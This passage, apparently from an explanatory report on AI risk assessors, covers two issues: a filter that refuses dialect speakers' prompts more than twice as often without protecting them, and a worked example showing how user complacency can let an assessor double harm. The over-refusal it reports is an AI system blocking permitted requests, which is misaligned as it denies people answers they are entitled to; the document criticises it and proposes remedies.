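Dialect speakers are turned away more than twice as often and get no extra protection. An overall accuracy figure would not show this, particularly if they are a small share of users. The developer has to measure false alarms and missed harm separately for each group, using labels that people from that group have checked. Collecting more dialect records may fix the problem. Until then, the operator can send flagged prompts to a human or a safer model instead of refusing them, so that a false alarm only delays the user's answer.

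### Trusting a low predicted risk

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that an assessor may lead people to confuse "safer" with "safe". Suppose a model would give 1,000 harmful replies in 100,000, and users notice and ignore 90% of them, so 100 do harm. An assessor that prevents 80% of the harmful replies leaves 200. If users stay as careful, 20 of these do harm. If they stop checking because the prompt has passed the assessor, all 200 do harm, twice as many as without an assessor.

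In this example, the assessor reduces harm only if users still catch more than half of the harmful replies that reach them. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the safety benefits outweigh the risk that users will check less, and they recommend educating users and designing systems to account for it. A filter that checks the output can still catch some of the remaining 200 harmful replies even when users no longer check for them.
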